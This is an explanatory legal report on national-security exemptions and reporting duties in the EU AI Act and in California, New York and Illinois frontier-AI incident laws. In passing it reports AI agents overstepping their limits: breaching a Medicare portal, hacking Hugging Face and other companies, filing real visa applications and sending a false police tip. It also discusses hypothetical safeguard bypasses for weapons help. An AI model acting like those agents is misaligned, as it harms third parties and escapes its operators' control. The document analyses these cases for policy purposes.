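# National security exemptions in civilian AI incident reporting laws

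## What AI incident reporting laws require and how security exemptions work

AI incident reporting laws require companies that build AI systems to notify a public authority when one of those systems causes serious harm, and in a few cases before it does. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such a law since 2024. These laws are civilian because the reports go to an AI regulator, an emergency agency, a financial supervisor or a state attorney general rather than a defence ministry. Each law also has clauses that defer to national security or to the business of a national government. These clauses are usually called "national security exemptions", but the term covers several different kinds of clause. A company that has a weapons-related incident (an event in which an AI system helps or could help to make or use a weapon, or fails while part of one) needs to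 know which kind applies.

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model. The testers ask it for help producing and spreading a pathogen, and the biologists who grade its answers conclude that it performs at an expert level. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and nobody has been harmed. Does the company have to tell anyone, and if so, who else may read its report?

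Such a result is a capability finding, meaning evidence, found before any harm has occurred, that a model can do something dangerous. In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) conclude that a US company may have no clear obligation to make alarming test behaviour public if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or industry-specific trigger. Most of the law on AI incidents concerns private reports to an authority rather than public disclosure.

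### What the reports are for

Incident reports warn of risks and let someone respond to them, for example by shutting off a system or alerting hospitals. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the California Legislature calls timely reporting essential for authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A response depends on the report reaching the right people quickly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI discovered that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare. The company waited a month to tell the government, leaving officials no chance to respond in that time, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

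Learning takes longer and needs more reports. One strange episode is easy to dismiss as a fluke, but a collection of them can show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming test behaviours seldom lead to anything. Hoefer (2026) makes this argument in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* and extends it to near misses, events that did no reportable harm but could foreseeably have done so. In one of Hoefer's cases, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and the harm was close to nil, but the episode is useful to anyone who designs test environments.

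Reports also let outsiders hold a company to account, chiefly because they contain dates. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. An outsider can see from the dates that most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

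These purposes depend on different readers. A warning needs to reach one official with the power to act. Learning requires a body that sees reports from many companies, and accountability requires a reader independent of both the company and any agency that may have failed to act on the report. A clause that excludes some readers can therefore defeat one purpose and leave the others largely intact.

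### The four laws

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable general models) have had to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Providers of high-risk AI systems have a separate duty to report to national authorities, with its own timetable.

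California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting*.

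The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

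Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day and sets the same 72-hour reporting deadline. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The act was signed on 6 July 2026, Capitol News Illinois reported, and its requirement for yearly outside audits begins in 2028.

As of December 2026, only the European and Californian duties are in force. The three state laws define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way, and most of the definition covers only incidents that have already caused harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

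### Three ways in which security limits reporting

A scope exclusion takes an activity outside a law, so no duty to report arises. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a targeting system that serves only an army mistakes a bus for a tank on a test range, its manufacturer has no duty under the Act to report the error. The state laws contain a narrower exclusion in their definition of "catastrophic risk", on which much of the reporting duty rests. The definition leaves out risk from lawful activity of the federal government. When an exclusion applies, the army's own investigators may know about a failure, but the civilian regulator does not learn of it and so cannot assess it, ask about it or tell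 how many others there have been.

A confidentiality exemption limits who may read an incident report but does not remove the duty to file it. All three state laws exempt incident reports from the state's public-records law, which lets anyone ask a public body for its documents. California's constitution requires the Legislature to give a reason when a statute restricts access to official writings, and the Legislature found that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The exemption is broader than that reason because it covers every critical safety incident report that OES receives, including those that contain nothing about weapons. OES still reads the reports and may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but the public cannot get them through a records request.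 The public may eventually see a yearly digest of anonymous, aggregated information, due from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, though each law bars the digest from including anything that would compromise national security.

Displacement occurs when a federal law, federal guidance document or contract replaces the civilian duty. Under SB 53, OES may designate a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and doing so satisfies the state's reporting rules even if the state never receives a report. The New York State Senate adopted the same mechanism but requires the developer to send the state office a copy of each federal report when it files the report. The Illinois General Assembly did not require copies, but will accept only a federal standard that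 also requires independent audits.

Unlike the New York and Illinois laws, California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body.

Where a federal standard displaces the state's, some part of government still learns of the incident, but the civilian authority no longer reviews it or decides who else should know. The effect of a contract is less predictable. California's clause does not require a contract that blocks a report to provide for another in its place, and if the contract provides for none, the result is hard to distinguish from a scope exclusion.

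Federal actions have made displacement a more practical possibility. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how AI companies should alert the federal government to incidents. The next day, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The state laws allow a guidance document to serve as a substitute, so a voluntary text could in principle qualify if its reporting standards match the state's.

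### The case for the limits and the case against

There are three arguments for limits, and they support different clauses. The first is that the treaty on which the EU rests leaves national security to the member states. *Recital 24* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, relies on that treaty and adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. A product regulator that second-guessed a weapon's performance would exceed its mandate, which is an argument for a scope exclusion. The second is that publishing a report can be dangerous. A useful report on the San Francisco test would set out which pathogen the testers chose, which steps the model got right and which safeguard failed to stop it, and those details could help someone with bad intentions. This danger justifies only a restricted readership. The third is that companies may be less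 candid if their reports can be used against them. A frank report records what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which, as Hoefer points out, is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that expects its reports to surface in court therefore has some reason to write less. This justifies, at most, additional limits on how the recipient may use the report. Neither the danger of publication nor the need for candour is a good reason to keep a report from every civilian authority.

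The simplest argument against limiting disclosure is that nobody outside an organisation can learn from a failure it doesn't report. The same general-purpose model can run both a consumer chatbot and a military planning tool, and a flaw that the military user finds and keeps secret stays in the chatbot. Secrecy also prevents outside scrutiny. In *Automating Authority*, the civil liberties group Statewatch objects that the EU is building infrastructure for "security AI" in policing and border control away from public view, and it treats exposure as the first step towards challenging the harm it expects. Leaving disclosure to a company's discretion hasn't worked especially well either. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal*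 asked for comment. Google's delay didn't rest on a national security claim, so it is evidence about discretion in general, but it would be odd to expect more openness from a company that can also make such a claim. Confidential reporting to a civilian authority partly meets this objection, because someone outside the company then knows about the failure. It does less for accountability, because outsiders who can't read the reports can't easily notice if the agency does nothing about them.

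### The order of questions

An excluded activity produces no report, so there is no point in asking who may read one until the earlier steps are clear. For any incident the questions run in this order:

1. Is the use in scope?
2. Is the event reportable?
3. Who receives the report?
4. Who may read it?

The biological weapons test is probably in scope. A company's trial of its own general-purpose model is not exclusively military, and SB 53 applies if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. This could change if the company had built this version solely for a defence ministry, or if a federal contract forbade it to discuss the results.

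But the test probably does not count as a reportable event, because it has harmed nobody, and both the European definition of a serious incident and most of the state definition depend on harm. This excludes plenty of more dramatic events too. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout by an AI agent so far has clearly met the bar in the state laws. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the hack, and the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, regards that as a mistake. The hack fell outside the law because of its narrow definition of an incident, not because of a security exemption.

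If the company's revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it must still send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and that summary could well include the finding. If the test had been a reportable incident, this would also be the point to check whether a federal standard had displaced the requirement to report to the state.

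The summary is exempt from California's public-records law, and within OES only staff with a specific need to know may see it. The public would most likely first learn of the finding when the company released the model, because a large developer must then publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, minus anything it has to redact for national security or public safety. If the company never releases the model, it does not have to publish the risk assessment summary.

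## Deciding whether a military or security use is outside the EU AI Act

A company that has had a weapons-related incident in the European Union should first check whether Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes the use in which the incident happened. If it does, the company does not have to report the incident under the Act, however serious the harm. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, has three parts that differ in scope.

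### What Article 2(3) excludes

The opening part is a constitutional reservation, under which the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of Union law and does not affect the member states' competences concerning national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. A private firm that runs an interception system for a national intelligence service is therefore in the same position as the service itself. This part does not contain the word "exclusively" or mention military or defence purposes.

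Most companies will rely on the Act's exclusion for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It applies "where and in so far as" an AI system is placed on the market, put into service or used only for those purposes, with or without modification.

The last part concerns systems that never reach the EU market. The Act normally covers a foreign provider if someone in the Union uses its system's output, to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running their software abroad. Without an exception, the Act would cover an American company that analysed satellite pictures at home and sent the results to a European army, even though it would not apply if the army ran the same software itself. The exception applies only if the output is used in the Union exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the company would lose it if the army passed the results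 on to customs officers.

Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the exclusion of both military and national security uses on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. It also relies on public international law, but only for military and defence uses. For national security, its additional grounds are the operational needs of the security services and the national rules that already bind them.

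The military argument at least relies on law that anyone can read, whereas the security argument depends on national rules that vary between member states. For the military argument, Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, list the 1907 Hague Regulations, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their protocols. They doubt that these treaties deter much, because enforcement comes years later, if at all. None of the treaties gives a civilian AI regulator a way to learn that a product has failed.

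### Applying the test

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) contains the fullest official reading of the exclusion. The guidelines cover practices that the Act bans, but Article 2(3) applies to the whole Act, so the same reading should hold for incident reporting. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 2(3) means. Together with Recital 24, they provide a four-step test.

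1. Look at the purpose of the system and ignore who owns it. A contractor that gathers intelligence for a national agency falls outside the Act. When a company markets a system, its own stated purpose counts: the Act takes the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Once the system is in use, the user's purpose counts as well.

2. Ask whether that purpose really is military, defence or national security. The Court of Justice defines national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, which includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. It has held that road safety and the organisation of the courts do not qualify. The Commission treats all law enforcement as inside the Act, even when the police are guarding against threats to public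 security. It also places the EU's own security agencies inside, including Europol and the border agency Frontex.

3. Check for any other purpose. "Exclusively" leaves no room for a product that is mostly military. If a company offers a facial recognition system to both an intelligence service and the police, it is selling a dual-use product and must make it comply with the Act. One civilian or police purpose is enough.

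4. Separate the uses. Because of the words "in so far", the same product can be inside the Act for one use and outside it for another. The intelligence service may use that dual-use system for intelligence work without following the Act. An army may likewise buy an ordinary civilian product, and its military use of the product stays outside. In the other direction, if police or aid workers use a military system, even temporarily, their use comes within the Act, and they must check that the system complies before they start.

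The second step is the hardest because national security and public security overlap. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), points out that EU law defines the two in similar terms. One EU regulation describes a threat to public security as one that could endanger essential public services or the survival of the population, which is close to the Court's definition of national security. The Court says that a threat to national security differs in nature and seriousness from the general and permanent risk of unrest or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou reads this as partly a distinction of time, between a severe threat that is present or foreseeable and a risk that is always there. This is hard to apply to a product because a supplier cannot know in advance which kind of threat its customers will use it against, so a supplier with any police customers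 should assume that the Act applies.

### A drone-image classifier on loan

Suppose a company builds a classifier that detects people and vehicles in drone footage. It sells the classifier only to one member state's army, and its manuals describe only battlefield reconnaissance. The classifier is outside the Act. If it mistakes a family car for an armoured vehicle and the army fires on the car, any resulting deaths would fit the Act's definition of a serious incident, but the Act would not require anyone to report them.

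In spring 2028 the army lends the classifier for three months to the national border agency, which wants to spot people crossing a river at night. Border control is not an excluded purpose and Recital 24 covers temporary uses, so the Act applies once the agency starts using the classifier. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems that detect or identify people in border control. The classifier therefore becomes a high-risk system, and providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. If the classifier misses a swimmer, the agency calls off its boat and the swimmer drowns, someone probably has to file a report. The army's own use remains excluded, so the same error on a military exercise that week would not have to be reported under the Act, even if it killed a soldier.

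The border agency probably takes on the provider's duties, because Article 25 assigns them to whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to help the new one, for instance by handing over technical documentation and disclosing known failure modes. But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A defence manufacturer has good reason to put that in its contract. It could also argue that a purely military sale never made it a provider under the Act. The agency might then have to explain why a system failed when it has no way to inspect the system and did not build it.

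Reporting duties also depend on the date of the loan. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses until 2 December 2027, so a loan in 2026 would bring the classifier within the Act without yet making it a high-risk system whose failures must be reported. High-risk systems already on the market or in service on 2 December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the border agency first borrowed the classifier in summer 2027 and nobody redesigned it, reporting duties might not begin until August 2030.

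The better view is that the grace period does not cover the 2028 loan, because it is for high-risk systems and the classifier was not one under the Act while only the army had it. The duty to report would then begin with the agency's first operational use. If the army bought the classifier in 2026, the agency could argue that the system was already in service before the deadline and that the grace period protects it. The Omnibus does not address systems that move from an excluded use to a civilian one, so the question remains open.

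If Frontex were the borrower, the Act would apply in the same way, but the European Data Protection Supervisor would oversee it instead of a national authority.

### General-purpose models in a defence ministry

The classifier is plainly an "AI system". A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, may not be, and the middle part of Article 2(3) excludes only "AI systems". Other parts of Article 2 distinguish models from systems. One excludes certain research on "AI systems or AI models", and another separately mentions companies that market general-purpose models when setting out whom the Act covers. The European Commission's FAQ also quotes a recital under which models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

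Read literally, the military exclusion covers a ministry's planning tool but not the model inside it. The company that supplies the model would still have duties under the Act, including reporting serious incidents if the model is one with systemic risk.

A government could reasonably argue the opposite, because the opening part of Article 2(3) protects member states' national security competences from the whole Act and is not limited to systems. It could say that this protection means little if the EU can demand incident reports about a model that a company built for the government's intelligence service. The argument is somewhat weaker for ordinary military work, because the opening part names only national security. A defence ministry would have to show that its use of the model fell in an area outside the scope of Union law. It could add that it makes little sense to regulate a component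 while excluding the weapon that contains it, though that is an argument about what the clause should cover.

The Commission has not resolved the point in its guidelines, which discuss the exclusion only in terms of systems. The public summary in the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* uses "system or model" for research and only "AI systems" for military purposes. This fits the literal reading, but the summary follows the Act's wording, so it is weak evidence that the Commission has taken a considered position. The question has practical importance because, as Constantino and van der Linden note, large language models can be very useful to armed forces.

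If a model is also sold to the public, its provider has duties towards the AI Office whether or not the Act covers the military use, so the question matters little. The difficult case is a model that a company supplies only to a defence ministry. A cautious provider would assume that the Act covers the model but not the ministry's application, and would agree with the ministry beforehand on what it may tell the AI Office.

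### How the clause was negotiated

The Commission's original proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". National security was added later, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group in The Hague. Slovenia added it to a compromise text while holding the presidency of the Council, which represents the national governments. The final wording emerged late in the negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission. It added defence purposes, covered marketing as well as use, and treated private firms the same as the state.

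*First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a legal commentary in French, concludes that the Council's position prevailed. It says the governments aimed to protect the Union's strategic autonomy and the member states' control over internal security. It also accepts, as a further reason for the exclusion, that rules for lethal autonomous weapons belong in an international agreement rather than a regional law. In 2026, lawmakers amended several paragraphs of Article 2 through the Omnibus but left Article 2(3) unchanged.

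Vogiatzoglou traces the wording to a text the Council adopted in 2021 for a proposed regulation on electronic privacy, and sees that text as the governments' response to defeats in court. In October 2020 the Court of Justice had decided two cases, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, about national rules that made telecoms companies keep customers' data or hand it over for security purposes. The Court rejected governments' argument that national security put such rules outside EU law. It accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests, but held that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by adopting a measure to protect national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* it held that what a state does itself may fall outside EU law, but that duties it imposes on private firms in a field that EU law regulates do not.

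Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, because it applies regardless of what type of entity carries out the activity. Vogiatzoglou argues that it therefore conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act. Constantino and van der Linden conclude from the same rulings only that the treaty did not require the Act to exempt national security or defence.

The Court's 2020 rulings weaken the claim that Article 4(2) compelled the AI Act's exclusion, but they do not clearly make the exclusion unlawful. The Court was interpreting an older privacy directive, which excluded state security activities but did not mention private firms, and it read that exclusion narrowly. The AI Act's exclusion expressly covers private firms, and EU lawmakers are generally free to regulate less than the treaty allows.

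Case law could still limit the clause, because the Court interprets security exceptions to EU law strictly. A strict reading of "exclusively" would bring more mixed products into the Act. Data protection law also still applies to many security systems. Vogiatzoglou argues, for example, that an intelligence tool that runs on personal data collected by an internet provider is still subject to EU privacy rules, even if the Act excludes it.

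### The critics' case and the governments' reply

ECNL's main objection is that nobody can decide in advance that a technology will serve only national security. It argues that developers will not build one system for investigating a bomb threat and another for investigating a drug gang. Its example is Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that was nominally a national security product but was allegedly also used by police forces. ECNL links Pegasus to human rights violations around the world. ECNL also feared that practices the Act bans or restricts, such as live facial recognition in public places, would return wherever a government invoked national security.

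Seven other organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, endorsed ECNL's alternative. It would have limited the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy and required national security exemptions to be necessary and proportionate in each case. Lawmakers did not adopt the proposal, and Computer Weekly reports that ECNL still considers the "blanket exemption" for national security one of the Act's basic flaws.

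Other critics worry about military systems that move into civilian use. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, who argues that a check at that point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or trained the model. Civilian authorities also lack a record of the system's earlier failures. When the border agency borrows the drone classifier, they have no reports from the years the army used it, so the agency must ask the army what went wrong and may not get a full answer.

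Besides the treaty argument, the governments can reply that military AI is already subject to rules. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are "de facto mandatory". For intelligence work, a good example is the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, which, according to Constantino and van der Linden, requires the services to ensure that their data are accurate and complete and that their algorithmic models are trustworthy. These duties resemble some of the AI Act's requirements, so it is fair to ask what a second set would add. But the two scholars also ask what happens in member states whose intelligence services have a worse record.

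This reply is reasonably convincing as an answer to the charge that military AI has no quality control, but less convincing on incident reporting. Procurement rules can oblige a supplier to tell its customer about a failure, but the customer is the army, and nothing in the reply shows that anyone outside the defence establishment would find out. Outsiders also can't easily check how good the other rules are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey partly because governments often do not publish their rules on military AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is missing or secret.

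The market may narrow the exclusion more than the critics expect. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) argues from the defence side that the boundary is porous and that civilian rules will affect armed forces by shaping the market they buy from. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many suppliers will find it profitable to build a separate product for security customers just to avoid the Act. If both are right, armies will often use products whose suppliers must already comply with the Act for their other customers. Under the fourth step of the test, though, the army's own use of such a product would still be excluded.

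### Who checks a military label

The obvious way to misuse Article 2(3) is to describe a product with both military and civilian uses as exclusively military. A provider could call its drone classifier a reconnaissance tool in every document and then quietly sell it to a police force. Because the provider's own documents establish the intended purpose, the provider supplies the evidence for its own claim.

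If a company claims that its product is not high-risk even though it falls within a sensitive area listed in Annex III, the company must document its reasoning and register the product in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. A company that relies on the military exclusion has to do none of this, because the exclusion removes all of the Act's duties, including these. National authorities and the Commission are responsible for applying the exclusion strictly, but the company does not have to notify them of the product.

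Regulators would have to find out some other way that a system treated as exempt is being sold or used for purposes the Act covers. A brochure might offer a "military" system to police, or a border agency's tender might name a product that is missing from the EU database. An invoice or software licence might show that an army and a police force are running the same version. Journalists and competitors are about as likely as regulators to come across such evidence.

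Besliu describes two European Defence Fund projects whose AI systems no EU institution has the authority to track once the funding ends. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund's role stops at research and development. FaRADAI is an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data are scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN is a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Both include companies that also develop dual-use AI. One of them, Indra, aims its IndraMind system at defence operations and at modernising civilian infrastructure, which on the Commission's reading would put the system inside the Act. This does not suggest that Indra has mislabelled the system, since both markets are public knowledge.

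Enforcement has not yet tested the boundary either. The bans on certain AI practices were among the first parts of the Act to apply, in February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that responsibility for enforcing them was split among many authorities and that none had announced any action. The lack of announced action is weak evidence about how often suppliers misuse the military label, since regulators are unlikely to find much misuse if they are not looking for it. A serious accident in civilian use might expose a false label, but the first duty to report that accident could fall on the company that chose the label.

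## Reporting a weapons-related incident under the EU AI Act

If Article 2(3) does not exclude the use, the company must decide whether the Act requires it to report the incident, and to whom. The Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as the drone classifier once the border agency borrows it, and Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the same definition of a serious incident.

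### Article 73 and Article 55

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the member state where it happened. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, in some cases, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A provider that lacks some of the facts can file an incomplete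 report and finish it later.

If the border agency has taken on the provider's duties and the swimmer dies after the classifier misses them, the agency has at most ten days to report the death. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the classifier in a way that could obscure the cause.

Some Article 73 reports may have to go to the AI Office. According to the Commission's summary of the article, this applies when the AI Office is the enforcer under Article 75(1), which covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The summary is not binding, and Article 73 itself names only national authorities, so a company in this position would be wise to send its report to both the AI Office and the national authority.

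Article 55 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers must report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

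Most weapons-related incidents that involve a chatbot or an agent would come under Article 55, because a system's high-risk status depends on what its provider intends it for, and providers don't intend chatbots to be used for making nerve agents. But one event can trigger both reporting duties. If the drone classifier ran on a large general-purpose model, the agency would report the drowning to the national authority, and the model's provider might have to report it to the AI Office.

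### When the duties apply

Article 55 already applies, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. They may therefore not yet have to report an incident that involves only an older model.

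The high-risk rules apply later, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the classifier and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as machinery, according to the industry federation Leaseurope (2026). In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, EU lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

The start date of Article 73 is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026, but the rules for the high-risk systems that the article covers would not yet apply on that date. The natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until the high-risk rules apply to their system. A provider whose system kills someone before then would still be safer reporting it, since a voluntary report takes little effort and a court might read the dates differently.

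Providers also lack settled guidance. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), but it does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft does not cover Article 55, but it is the most detailed official explanation of the definition that both articles share, so providers of general-purpose models can reasonably use it with some caution.

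### Whether a weapon counts as a serious incident

The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
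- serious harm to property or the environment

Suppose a man gets past a chatbot's safeguards and uses its advice to plan the production of a nerve agent, but the police arrest him before he makes any. None of the four results has occurred, so the company probably does not have to report what its model did. The word "indirectly" allows for a long chain of causes, but the chain must still end in harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* notes that the OECD calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard" and reserves "AI incident" for actual harm. The AI Act does not require anyone to report hazards.

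An incident can become reportable if someone uses an AI system to make a toxic agent, spills some and needs hospital treatment. The Commission's draft counts a condition that requires hospital treatment as serious harm to health, and the definition does not exclude harm to the person who misused the system. Poisoning a neighbour would also count, and contaminating soil might too.

The company could still dispute causation by arguing that the man could have found the same instructions in a chemistry library. Under the draft, an AI failure is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This test is fairly easy to meet, because even if the man could eventually have made some nerve agent using a library, he might not have made the same one at the same place and time. The draft also excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected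 use, but developers expect people to seek help with chemical weapons, since they test for it and train their models to refuse.

It is harder to determine whether there was an incident or malfunction at all. The draft defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider's documentation states, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A model that should have refused a request but didn't has malfunctioned, while one released without any refusal training has arguably performed as its provider intended. The word "incident" may cover the second case, because the Act does not define it and the Commission advises against a strict distinction between the two terms. Otherwise, a provider might avoid reporting deaths by leaving out safeguards, which would be perverse.

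For cyber weapons, the main obstacle to reporting is the requirement that the disruption be "irreversible". If an AI agent writes malware that shuts down an electricity substation for two days, the disruption is serious but reversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include disabling a substation that would take years to replace and corrupting patient records that nobody can reliably restore. A provider that cannot tell within two days whether the damage is permanent should file an initial report. A temporary blackout might still count if it causes other harm, such as the death of a patient on a ventilator. Ruined equipment can count as serious harm to property if it can no longer be used for its purpose and the damage exceeds 5% of its purchase price.

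A hacker who uses a model to steal the medical files of two million people has interfered with their right to data protection, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The definition does not require such an infringement to be "serious", but the Commission would count only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale. Stealing the medical files would probably meet that test, but stealing a weapons blueprint probably would not, even though the blueprint may be far more dangerous.

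A regulator would struggle to use the same branch of the definition to cover a capability finding. It could argue that the Act's safety duties protect fundamental rights, so a company that fails to control a dangerous model has infringed them. But this would turn almost any breach of the Act into a serious incident, which is hard to reconcile with a list of four specific harms and with the Commission's narrow reading. The argument is even weaker for the San Francisco test, because Article 55 requires providers to test models for dangerous abilities.

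### An attack that another law already covers

Providers may not have to report even a harmful cyberattack fully under Article 73. Some providers of Annex III systems are already subject to another EU law with equivalent reporting duties, such as the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, and need to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73. Freshfields gives systems that manage energy, water and transport networks as examples. If such a system failed during an attack and damaged a water plant, the provider would report the damage under the other law.

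This displacement is milder than in the American clauses, because the report still goes to a civilian authority, though perhaps one that knows more about networks than about AI.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves "without undue delay" undefined, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives it numbers. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. In Commitment 9, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to track, document and report serious incidents. The deadlines largely match those of Article 73:

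| Result of the incident | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

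The Article 73 deadline runs from awareness of the incident, whereas the Code's deadline runs from awareness that the company's model was involved. This difference matters for weapons incidents because the police may take months to search an attacker's laptop and find the chat logs. A provider that first learns of its model's role from a trial has not missed the Code's deadline. However, signatories can't just wait to be told, because they promise to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases.

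An initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, and the company's response or its recommendations to the authorities. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis that describes the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. For the nerve agent, this analysis would be close to a guide to repeating the attack. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

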